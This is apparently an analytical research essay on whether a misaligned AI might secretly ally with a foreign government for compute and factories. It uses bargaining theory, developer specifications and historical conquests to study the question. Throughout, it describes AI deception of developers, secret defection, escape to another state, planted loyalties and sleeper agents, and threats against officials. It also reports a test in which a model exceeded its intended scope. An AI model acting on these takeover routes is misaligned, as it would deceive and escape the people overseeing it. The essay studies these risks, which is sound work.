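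Export controls therefore have two opposing effects on the strategic-alignment argument. They make China a less useful partner for an AI, since it has fewer chips to share, but they also give China more reason to want an AI as a partner. The shortage of chips matters more to an AI that is short of compute. An AI that already has enough compute and wants factories would lose little, and would find the Chinese government more eager to listen.

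### How long an AI would need somebody else's factories

The argument depends on an AI that is capable enough to interest a government but can't yet supply itself. If that stage lasts only a few weeks, there won't be time to negotiate, let alone build anything. The stage might be short, or might never matter, for three reasons. The first is that software can improve without new factories. Stanford HAI, which publishes a yearly survey of AI, cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model with nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4. It gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers chose and cleaned its training data more carefully. Graylin says some models small enough to run on an iPhone now perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier.

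An AI that could make such improvements to itself might go from being a useful employee to being beyond its developer's control in less time than it takes to build a data centre. But it would still need factories to make steel and memory chips, so the improvements would shorten the stage only if the AI could use its new abilities to take over existing factories, by hacking them or persuading the people who run them.

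Robots might also build the factories quickly. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, predicts that once AI can do physical work through robots, the economy could grow by tens of percent a year, and that "rapidly multiplying robot factories" would give the leading country an overwhelming advantage within a decade at most. That is extremely fast for an economy, but perhaps not for an AI planning a betrayal, since output growing at 30% a year takes more than two and a half years to double. The first robot factories would also have to be built using existing factories, so whoever owned those would be an attractive partner at the start.

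It isn't clear which country that would favour. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks that by default the United States could end up with as much as 99% of world output. But the same article calls it "genuinely unclear" which country would get there first and which would win the "industrial explosion" that followed. The two claims are roughly compatible, since the first describes the most likely outcome and the second how uncertain it is, but an AI choosing a country early on would have to do so without knowing which would win.

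The third possibility is Shulman's central case, in which people unknowingly build everything for the AI. Epoch AI puts investment in AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year. The AI would still depend on human factories, perhaps for many years, but those factories would be in its home country and already working for it.

Dependence could last a long time because the physical part of the industry grows slowly. CNAS (2026) reported in May that AI chip production had become the main limit on new computing power, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Epoch AI adds that the leading AI companies have been growing faster than the world's total supply of chips, partly by taking a larger share of it. Their share can't grow forever, and once it stops growing, they can keep up their pace only if chip production speeds up, which Epoch thinks would take dramatic changes to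 the economy.

Robot installations are growing more slowly still. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The International Federation of Robotics expects yearly robot installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. If both trends held for those three years, new computing power would grow nearly sixteenfold and robot installations by 23%. The computing power available for planning would therefore grow much faster than the number of machines available to carry out the plans. But the robot forecast assumes that ordinary market trends continue, and it would be much too low if AIs began designing and running the factories.

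Much of the disagreement is about why a chip factory takes years to build. A very capable AI could remove most of the delay if it comes mainly from engineers working out difficult problems, but much less if it comes mainly from waiting for concrete to set, machines to arrive from the Netherlands and each test batch to spend weeks passing through the plant. Huawei's difficulties suggest that both matter. Its engineers lack some of TSMC's knowledge, but they also lack the machines, which perfect instructions would not supply by themselves.

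CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes wrote in August 2026, describes ways Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power as highly capable AI systems arrive. A RAND report uses an economic model of a leading country and a follower to study when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. The model tracks the gaps between the two countries in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. If the leader's AI changed sides, the gap in technology could close in a day, as soon as the follower had the weights, but the gap in hardware would be as large as before.

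If the leader's advantage does compound, a partnership with the follower is worth most early on, before the follower has fallen too far behind to be useful, so an AI considering a foreign deal would have a reason to hurry. Forethought similarly expects the middle powers' bargaining power to shrink the longer they wait.

If the AI had to keep the deal secret throughout, it would have another reason to prefer a country whose factories are already running over one that promises to build them, because a slower deal is more likely to be exposed before it pays off. Suppose the chance of exposure is 20% a year, and exposure at any point leaves the AI with nothing. In the "promising deal" from the earlier example, the foreign government has a 0.8 chance of accepting and, if it accepts, a 0.8 chance of keeping its promise. If that deal takes four years to pay off, it is worth about 10.5 units, just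 above the 10 for staying put. If it takes five years, it is worth about 8.4, and the AI should refuse it. A long period of dependence therefore gives an AI more reason to look for a partner, but also gives its developer more time to discover the deal.

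## Whose goals the AI would have

An AI that wanted only what its developer intended would have no reason to form a secret partnership with a foreign country, but developers can intend different things. One might want an AI that follows orders, another might want one that serves its country, and a third might want one that behaves ethically no matter who gives the orders. A few people inside the company may have private plans for it. Training may also produce a goal that nobody intended.

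The table shows how an AI with each kind of goal would most likely respond in three situations. In the first, a foreign government secretly offers the AI its own data centres. In the second, the AI's home government orders it to shut down hospitals in a country that the government is at peace with. In the third, foreign spies steal the AI's weights and run them on their own computers.

| What the AI aims at | Secret foreign offer | Order to shut down hospitals | Stolen weights |
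|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying whoever operates it | Reports the offer to its operator | Obeys, if the operator passes the order on | Works for the spies |
| Serving its home state | Refuses and reports the offer | Obeys, if the order comes from the right official | Refuses, or sabotages the spies' work |
| Broad ethical principles | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses harmful work, may do harmless work |
| Secretly serving a few people | Accepts only if those people gain | Does whatever suits those people | Looks for ways to help those people |
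| Something nobody intended | Accepts if the offer beats staying put | Obeys while obedience is useful | Works for the spies while that is useful |

The AI changes sides for reasons of its own only in the bottom row. A government could also lose its AI in several of the other rows, and some of those losses would look like defection to outsiders.

### Obedience, patriotism and principle

Whether an obedient AI is safe depends on who gives it orders. If a rival country's spies stole its weights and ran it, the AI would work for them without betraying anyone, since it would still be doing what its developer trained it to do. A developer could try to make it obey one particular company wherever it runs, but it would still help the rival if that company decided to sell the rival its services.

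An AI loyal to its home state would refuse to help with such a sale and might report the company. But somebody has to speak for the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes military robots whose makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In some situations, these robots would carry out illegal orders. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, said in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that current American law might allow robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief. If the commander-in-chief made a private arrangement with a foreign power, those robots would help carry it out.

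An AI with broad ethical principles would refuse an order to shut down the hospitals. It would refuse the same order from the rival, so it would not be siding with either country, though the government that gave the order might call the refusal treason. The AI would probably turn down the secret offer as well, because accepting would mean deceiving the people it works for.

An AI's refusal can still affect who wins. If a country relied on an AI for its air defence and the AI stopped work over an order it thought criminal, the country's enemies would benefit even though the AI had done nothing to help them. Davidson thinks that if 10% of a country's military AIs were secretly loyal to someone planning a coup, and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough for the coup to succeed. A developer who trains an AI to stay out of political conflicts is therefore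 also deciding, perhaps without noticing, who would win some of them.

Principles that set an aim are harder to classify than principles that forbid certain acts. A rule against attacking hospitals gives an AI no reason to work for a foreign government, but an instruction to do as much good as possible might give it one, if it concluded that another country would make better use of the AI's medical research. If the developer meant the AI to act on such conclusions, then the developer allowed it to help the other country. If the developer never imagined this, the AI has a goal that differs from the intended one, and sending the research abroad would be strategic defection even though the motive was kind.

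### Loyalty to a few people

Forethought thinks foreign adversaries might plant secret loyalties in AI systems, but it worries most about the leaders of AI projects. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AIs could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would then build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually into military systems that other people had ordered and tested, and no other human would need to know. Forethought's scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, although researchers had already built small "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it.

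Suppose an AI of this kind sends weapon designs to a rival foreign government because the chief executive wants somewhere safe to live if his coup fails. This would look like the letter case to officials at home, but the AI would stop helping the rival government as soon as the chief executive no longer needed it.

Evidence that someone tried to train a loyalty into an AI doesn't show that the AI has it. Forethought also considers coups in which the plotters use AIs that only pretend to share their aims. Such a coup might succeed for a time, until the AIs took power for themselves. An investigator who found the chief executive's instructions in the training data might therefore stop investigating too early. The AI could have let the chief executive believe his training had worked, and sent the designs abroad for reasons he knew nothing about.

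### Goals that nobody intended

An AI with an unintended goal would defect only if a foreign partnership served that goal better than the alternatives. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses an objection of this kind by Nathaniel Sharadin. He argues that whether an action promotes a goal depends on what else the agent could do, and that for many goals, seeking enormous power is no better than seeking a moderate amount. An AI might also do better by working directly on its goal than by collecting resources that would help with any goal.

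They reply that the benefits of disempowering humanity would be very large and that a sufficiently superior AI would find it easy. This reply does little to support the strategic-alignment argument, which concerns AIs that still need a partner. Seeking power is difficult and risky for those AIs, so Sharadin's comparison matters more.

Two of their other replies help more. The first distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. More resources nearly always help with an open-ended goal, and they think developers have strong incentives to build AIs with such goals. They also point out that an AI can use less effective means alongside the most effective ones, just as people drink water and also look after their health in less important ways. An AI could do its main work at home while a copy of it looked for data centres abroad.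 Both replies assume that the AI plans towards some fairly stable goal, and critics dispute that current models have one.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think AI would still be dangerous if alignment were solved. If an AI does what its designers or users want and is powerful enough, whoever controls it could use it to dominate everyone else. They argue that many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. In a rivalry between two states, training an AI to be more obedient makes it less likely to defect, but also more likely to comply when the government that controls it uses it as a weapon.

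### Misaligned with whom?

In a forum exchange, Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt discussed whether "misalignment" is the right name for the problem. Greenblatt, who studies how to keep untrusted AIs under control, expected rogue AIs to look for human allies, so a conflict might have AIs and humans on both sides. He added that the AIs that had not gone rogue might also be misaligned, and might not care much which side won.

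In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread of his short posts, Barnett replied that misalignment couldn't then be the main concern. AIs, he said, would be additional agents with their own values, as people are, and each would be aligned with some parties and misaligned with others. Greenblatt gave the example of an AI that escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies with North Korea, which he said would not have happened without technical problems of misalignment. Barnett answered that an AI aligned with North Korea isn't misaligned in the abstract, and that an OpenAI system aligned with the United States but not with North Korea is mostly the same problem in reverse. He blamed wars mainly on the breakdown of institutions that normally keep the peace between parties with different values.

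He then asked whether the escape to North Korea was a technical or a political failure, and how anyone could tell. Greenblatt thought that either technical or political measures could in principle have prevented it. The developer hadn't wanted the AI to escape, so some technical safeguard had failed. Without human conflict, the AI would have had no one to ally with, but he thought that ending all such conflict might be quite a bit harder than fixing the technical problems.

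Greenblatt seems right about this example. Both failures were necessary, so calling the example "technical" or "political" is mostly a judgement about which failure would have been easier to prevent. A developer can do more about its own training and security than about the Korean peninsula. Barnett's symmetry also holds only if the AI shares North Korea's aims. Pyongyang couldn't rely on an AI that went there for data centres.

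Governments often work with unreliable partners, and Barnett thinks that agents with conflicting values can live together under laws. He says he would be happy to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values. Legal rights would make defection less attractive by improving an AI's position at home, but they would also give it, openly and perhaps permanently, some of the power that the AI in Shulman's story has to bargain for in secret.

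Barnett and Greenblatt disagreed less about who would fight whom. Barnett expected conflicts among AIs, with humans on both sides, rather than AIs joining existing human conflicts along today's lines. For Greenblatt, the basic question was how far people would act as a cartel and refuse to work with any AI group against other humans. Existing conflicts make a complete cartel much less likely, since any group that is losing has a reason to leave it. If both are right, an AI might end up on one country's side only because its real opponent, another AI, was on the other side.

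### What developers and regulators ask for

None of the leading developers' published aims matches one row of the table exactly. OpenAI's come closest to obedience. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI writes that models should understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, other developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A government can direct the model as a customer, but has no separate place in this hierarchy.

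In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". He thinks OpenAI wants its models to warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. The models should also support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. A model that followed these rules wouldn't secretly write to a foreign ministry or have another AI do so.

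Even so, OpenAI doesn't want its models to serve whoever holds power. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) rejects AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". But this is about how society should share AI, and it leaves open what a model should do when a legitimate customer uses it to concentrate power.

Anthropic relies more on character than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, and thinks OpenAI's new Model Spec has widened the gap. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical judgements, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

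Under the constitution, if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become passive, without deceiving or sabotaging the thieves. So it would neither work for them, as an obedient AI would, nor fight them on America's behalf. This protection may not last long, since the thieves could post-train the model to remove it. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

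The state is much more prominent in China's requirements. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites people to overthrow the government, endangers national security or damages the country's image. Providers can meet these rules through post-training, which may give a model a national leaning, or partly by filtering its answers. But the rules are about what a model says, and a model that gave an approved answer to every question about Taiwan could still copy itself abroad. The rules also cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they can exclude a laboratory's internal research model, which would have the most to offer another country.

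### How far training achieves these aims

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Anthropic has also had trouble with a model's behaviour. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. The model's behaviour was a failure of training, but it doesn't show that the model had a lasting goal of its own, because the testers had set the goal.

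In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up across most situations. It separately claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which would include a planted loyalty, is low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal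 version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that nothing was redacted and no conclusions changed.

For the strategic-alignment argument, the reason today's models are judged safe matters more than the judgment itself. If they are safe mainly because they can't do enough harm, we can't infer much from their record about an AI that could plan a secret partnership with a foreign government and hide it for years.

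Training may also fail to carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), who leads the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that reliably refuses to discuss treason with a user may have learned how to handle such conversations, but little about what to do when it is running a company's network and a foreign official offers it a data centre. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a developer would learn less from reading the model's written reasoning about the offer.

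evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, was more positive about the models of the time, judging most of them "pretty well aligned", but was very worried about future ones. Newer evidence may not settle whether that optimism was justified. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks, and an AI that planned to defect would also have reason to score well.

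## Whether a bargain between an AI and a government would hold

Patel immediately objected to the deal Shulman described. He could imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang that wanted a server farm and couldn't rent one from Amazon, but he hoped that even China or Russia would turn down a "faustian bargain" with something they knew was an AI.

Shulman replied, "one might hope that", and described how the AI could argue its case. It could point out that it never voted for the officials who are supposed to control it. It could say it has nothing against people and promise to treat its partners well afterwards, since doing so would require little of it. Shulman called this promise "not totally unbelievable." The AI could also warn that somebody else may accept if this government refuses. Shulman expected such an AI to negotiate better than any human politician, to know its counterparts' secrets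 from hacking, and to threaten individual leaders if persuasion failed.

Skilled people do talk others into terrible bargains. Patel mentioned Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced southern segregationists that he was their ally and then worked against them as president. But Shulman's warning about rivals could work even on a government that nobody had fooled. Its officials might see what was wrong with the deal and still take it because they expected another country to. Whether that would be reasonable depends on how bad the deal is, and a theory about why countries go to war offers a way to work this out.

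### Why both sides could want a deal and not get one

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out a bargaining model of war. War destroys things, so two sides that agree on how a war would probably go should both prefer to divide the prize accordingly without fighting. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies this model to humans and AIs. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, and a war would destroy a fifth of it, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 of the original prize, from fighting. Both sides are better off with any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4.

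Goldstein thinks talks between humans and AIs could easily fail. The two sides may disagree about who would win, or lack the shared conventions that help human enemies limit a war, such as sparing cities or stopping at a coastline. One side may also be growing stronger, which could let it break the bargain later. He considers only AIs with roughly human levels of power, because a far stronger AI would have no need to bargain with us. An AI that needed a foreign government's help would probably also have roughly human levels of power.

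A bargain has a commitment problem when both sides know in advance that one of them will later be able to profit by breaking it. Goldstein is mostly concerned with AIs that gain power as their software improves, but he notes that a bargain can also shift power by itself. His example, taken from Fearon, is the Golan Heights. Whoever holds this high ground has a military advantage, so neither side can safely give it up in return for a promise. Data centres under an AI's sole control would be similar. Control of them would also determine whether humans could switch the AI off, and Goldstein expects compromise on that to be unusually hard.

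Suppose a government and an AI are bargaining over control of the country, which is worth 1 (all numbers here are invented). If they fought today, the AI would win with probability 0.2. Once the government had built factories for it, that probability would be 0.8. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won.

| | Today | After the factories are built |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning a fight | 0.2 | 0.8 |
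| What the AI can expect from fighting | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| What the government can expect from fighting | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Most the government can keep without a fight | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the government refuses the deal, it can expect at least 0.7, even if the AI attacks. If it builds the factories, the AI will later settle for no less than 0.7, which leaves the government with 0.3 at most. The AI might sincerely promise to take only 0.2 forever, and both sides would prefer that to fighting today. But nothing would force the AI to keep its promise once the factories were running, so a government that foresees this will refuse the deal.

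The example so far leaves out the deal's main attraction, which is that the AI's technology could make the country much richer. If the prize and the costs of fighting grew in proportion, 0.3 of the new prize would be worth more than 0.7 of the old one once the prize reached about 2.3 times its original size. If the AI bargained hard and left the government only the 0.1 it could get by fighting, the prize would have to grow sevenfold. A superintelligence might manage either. But the AI's chance of winning might also rise above 0.8, and growth would do little to compensate a government that mainly wants to stay in charge.

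A government could also misjudge its position. Goldstein expects people to overrate their chances against AIs, because many assume that AIs will never be more than docile servants. In his paper, this overconfidence makes war more likely, but it would also make Shulman's deal more likely. Officials who were sure they could always cut the power might put the AI's later chance of winning at 0.3, so they would expect to keep up to 0.8 and would accept. The AI would have an incentive to encourage this mistake while also showing how useful it could be.

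Goldstein's analysis leaves out the private interests of leaders, which could matter a lot in a dictatorship. Suppose a dictator thinks he has a 40% chance of holding on to power without the AI's help. Keeping 0.7 for the country is then worth only 0.28 to him, so he might prefer a deal that leaves the country with 0.3 but has the AI protect him, even though that deal is worse for the country.

### What could rescue the deal

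In the example, the goods that Shulman's AI hands over at the start would have to be worth at least 0.4, the difference between 0.3 and 0.7. They would also have to be things the AI couldn't take back. A cure for a disease would qualify, but a fleet of robots might not.

Weapons could also help by keeping the government strong. If they held the AI's later chance of winning at 0.5, the AI would settle for 0.4 and the government could keep up to 0.6. But the government would be relying on weapons the AI had designed, and Shulman expects hostile AIs to build hidden weaknesses into systems they design. Patel recalled that one of the developers of the Unix operating system had revealed a way to give himself secret access to machines that ran it.

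The two sides could also make the exchange gradually. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational opponents may be able to avoid war when power shifts smoothly, and adds that sudden shifts are among the most dangerous. Suppose the government builds the factories in six stages, each of which raises the AI's chance of winning by 0.1 and lowers the maximum the government can keep by the same amount. If the AI cheats after the first stage, the government has lost little and can stop building. The government could also decide from the start to stop after three stages, when both sides have an even chance of winning.

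Gradual exchange works only if each stage is as small as it looks. AI systems sometimes improve abruptly, and one that used its first data centre to redesign itself might go from 0.3 to 0.8 in a single stage. Gradual exchange is also slow, which gives the AI's developer more time to discover it. And if both sides know which exchange will be the last, whoever moves second in that exchange has little reason to deliver.

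People who don't trust each other usually rely on a court to enforce their agreements. An enforcer here would have to know about a secret deal and still be able to hurt the AI after it had its factories. The United States might be strong enough, but it would want to destroy the factories whether or not the AI kept its word, so fear of the United States would give the AI no reason to keep it. The foreign government could instead install its own kill switch in the data centres, but an AI that accepted this would be giving up the control it had asked for.

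The remaining reason to accept is the fear that a rival will. Suppose refusing is worth 0.7 if no other country takes the deal, but only 0.1 if one does, because that country would then dominate the others. If accepting is worth 0.3, the government should accept once it thinks the chance of a rival accepting is above two-thirds. If accepting is worth only 0.2, the threshold rises to five-sixths. These are high thresholds, but an AI that could write to several governments at once would try to make each believe that another was about to accept. Shulman also thinks an AI could quickly make its allies' forces too dangerous to attack, which would protect any government that accepted and leave those that refused worse off.

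### Why a strong AI might still pay

All of this assumes that an AI able to take more than it agreed to would do so. The economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that it might hold back out of self-interest. The AI in his model cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. The AI gains more by stealing unless humans punish the theft, and they will do so only if they would lose less by punishing it than from the theft itself.

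Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step. When they can no longer punish the AI, they may still be able to move to a rival AI's territory, so a patient AI steals less to keep them. Even if they can't leave, the AI loses by taking everything, because people with nothing to gain from their work produce less. Suppose it could seize 10 units this year and 1 a year afterward from a ruined population, or take 4 every year as a tax. Taxing is better if the AI values each year's units more than two-thirds as much as the previous year's.

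In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later. If ignoring them is worth 3 to the AI and the zinc is worth 5, it will pay as long as the wait reduces the zinc's value by no more than 40%. Thompson adapted this part from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

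Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. This is somewhat reassuring for a government considering Shulman's deal, since an AI with a 0.8 chance of winning a fight might never start one. But the model assumes that the AI needs what people produce, and Shulman's AI wants robots so that it won't need people's output. If stolen factories could produce 5 units a year without human workers, the AI would gain more by stealing them than by taxing people 4 units a year, no matter how patient it was.

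Thompson argues that even a very capable AI might leave zinc to humans because it had better uses for its processing power. That gives it a reason to trade with them, but it might gain more by using their land and electricity for more robots. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect. He suggests that humans might pay it to do less damage, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

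His argument about patience is stronger. An AI that can be backed up has no natural lifespan, so it may care a lot about the distant future. But Shulman's deal is for AIs that can't wait. Such an AI might promise anything to get a copy of itself abroad and become patient only once the copy was safe.

Thompson's standard for avoiding catastrophe is also lower than any government would accept as the aim of a partnership. An AI could meet it while ruling as a "rational autocrat" that taxes people forever, or even as a slave-owner that keeps people healthy because sick people produce less.

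### Why the AI would trust the government

In Thompson's bleakest case, people deliver the zinc the AI has paid for because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have. An AI writing secretly to a foreign ministry has no such power. If it sends its best designs first, the government can keep them and build nothing. If it sends a copy of itself, the government can post-train the copy to obey, and the AI's chance of winning a fight may fall from 0.2 to almost zero before any construction begins.

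The AI has some protection. A government can't steal designs that don't exist yet, so the AI can deliver its work in instalments and stop if the data centres don't appear. The original AI, still running at home, could also approach another country or tell its own government about the deal. Telling its own government would expose the AI too, so that threat is credible mainly when the AI has little left to lose. Instalments stop working if the foreign government can train its copy of the AI to produce the remaining designs, so an AI might send designs for a long time before it sent its weights.

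The AI's home country could make a better offer. In the earlier example of a promising foreign deal, the partnership was worth 40 units if it succeeded, but only about 20 after allowing for the chance of failure. A home offer worth 21 would beat it if the AI were sure of receiving what it was promised. If the AI thought there was an even chance of that, the offer would have to be worth more than 40.

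The United States has far more compute to offer than any rival, and it could make an agreement openly. But to negotiate, an AI would first have to admit that its goals differed from its developer's, and the developer might then retrain it. Rewarding an AI for staying would also encourage other AIs to threaten to leave, and the AI could accept the reward and still send a copy abroad. If the reward were data centres that nobody else could switch off, the home government would have the same commitment problem as the foreign one.

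Goldstein proposes changes that could make bargains with AIs easier to keep. One is to cap improvements in AI capabilities, so that a bargain struck this year would still suit both sides next year. He also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, and perhaps giving them territory. Barnett similarly proposes bringing AIs into the legal system.

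Citizenship would probably do the most to help a home country compete, because courts and voters could hold the government to promises that a foreign ministry could break in secret. A separate AI state is riskier because it would openly give AIs much of what Shulman's AI wants from North Korea, although other governments could at least watch what it built. A cap on capabilities would make the AI's strength more predictable, but it wouldn't remove the advantage an AI gains from controlling factories.

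### Agreeing in advance to refuse

With the numbers used above, a government should refuse the AI if it is sure that all the others will refuse, and accept if it is sure that at least one other will accept. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to wander off does better chasing a hare. The governments therefore mainly need to reassure one another that they will refuse.

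Shulman says the great powers are in a "foolish prisoner's dilemma", which is harder to escape because each side gains by cheating even when the other keeps its word. That description would be right if one country could dominate all the others by being the only one to accept, since accepting alone might then be worth more than 0.7. An agreement would need inspections and penalties as well as reassurance.

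In autumn 2026, the United States and China held several rounds of talks that covered AI risks. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks. Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

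The next day, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, due to meet in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The governments couldn't agree on what to call the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a channel for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, and the Chinese State Council on one for "AI incidents".

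Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents the call to keep AI under human control as Xi's own statement, not a joint commitment. Bessent reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

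None of these announcements commits either government to refuse an offer from an AI, or to tell the other about one. Still, if officials in Beijing received a letter from an American AI, they could use the incident channel to forward it to Washington, which could try to shut the AI down. China would lose a possible source of technology but would also make that technology harder for anyone else to get. Each government could test the other by sending fake letters, and large data centres are hard to hide, so cheating would carry some risk.

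A promise between two countries would not bind the rest. If an AI could write to five other governments, each with an independent 20% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepted would be about 67%, just above the two-thirds threshold at which the government in the example should accept. But a small country might not be able to do much with the AI's help. If the small country's acceptance left the larger country with 0.4 instead of 0.1, the larger country should refuse however likely the small one was to accept. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might therefore be enough if an AI needs a large industrial base, but not if a few protected data centres in North Korea would do.

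## What historical conquests and written scenarios can show

People have accepted help from dangerous outsiders before. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, far too few to defeat the Aztec empire on their own. But peoples who resented Aztec rule joined him, and they made up the overwhelming majority of the army that took the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. The Spaniards then gradually subjugated their allies as well. Shulman described this conquest to Patel and thought an AI could do something similar, with human factions doing much of the work of subjugating humanity while each pursued its own interests.

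He credited the comparison to an OpenAI employee. This was evidently Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there at the time and later led *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* in 2020 to answer people who thought an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. Besides Cortés, his examples are Francisco Pizarro, who overthrew the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

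Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons explain these conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised on earlier conquests. He therefore suggests picturing an AI takeover as a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers that end up ruling.

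Kokotajlo sometimes overstates the conquerors' success. He says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but Albuquerque's attack on Aden failed that year, and he didn't secure Hormuz until 1515. Kokotajlo also says the conquistadors had few failures, but Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528 and only four are known to have survived. The evidence for Spanish cunning comes largely from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, that they wrote to present the conquest as a just war and made the local people seem childlike. They were therefore unlikely to give their allies much credit for shrewdness.

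Patel added the example of the British East India Company, which allied with some Indian rulers against others and slowly took over the subcontinent. At Plassey in 1757, the Company's commander, Robert Clive, led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against a Bengali army of perhaps 50,000. He won largely because Mir Jafar, one of that army's commanders, had secretly agreed to hold back his troops in return for the throne.

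An AI that guarded one country's networks and made a deal with another would be in Mir Jafar's position rather than Clive's. The East India Company made Mir Jafar ruler of Bengal but removed him three years later when he couldn't meet its demands for money. Cortés never defected to another state. He disobeyed the governor of Cuba, who had sent him, but claimed Mexico for the king of Spain. His story is better evidence that a faction might accept an AI's help than that an AI would want to change sides.

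### Where the comparison with Cortés fails

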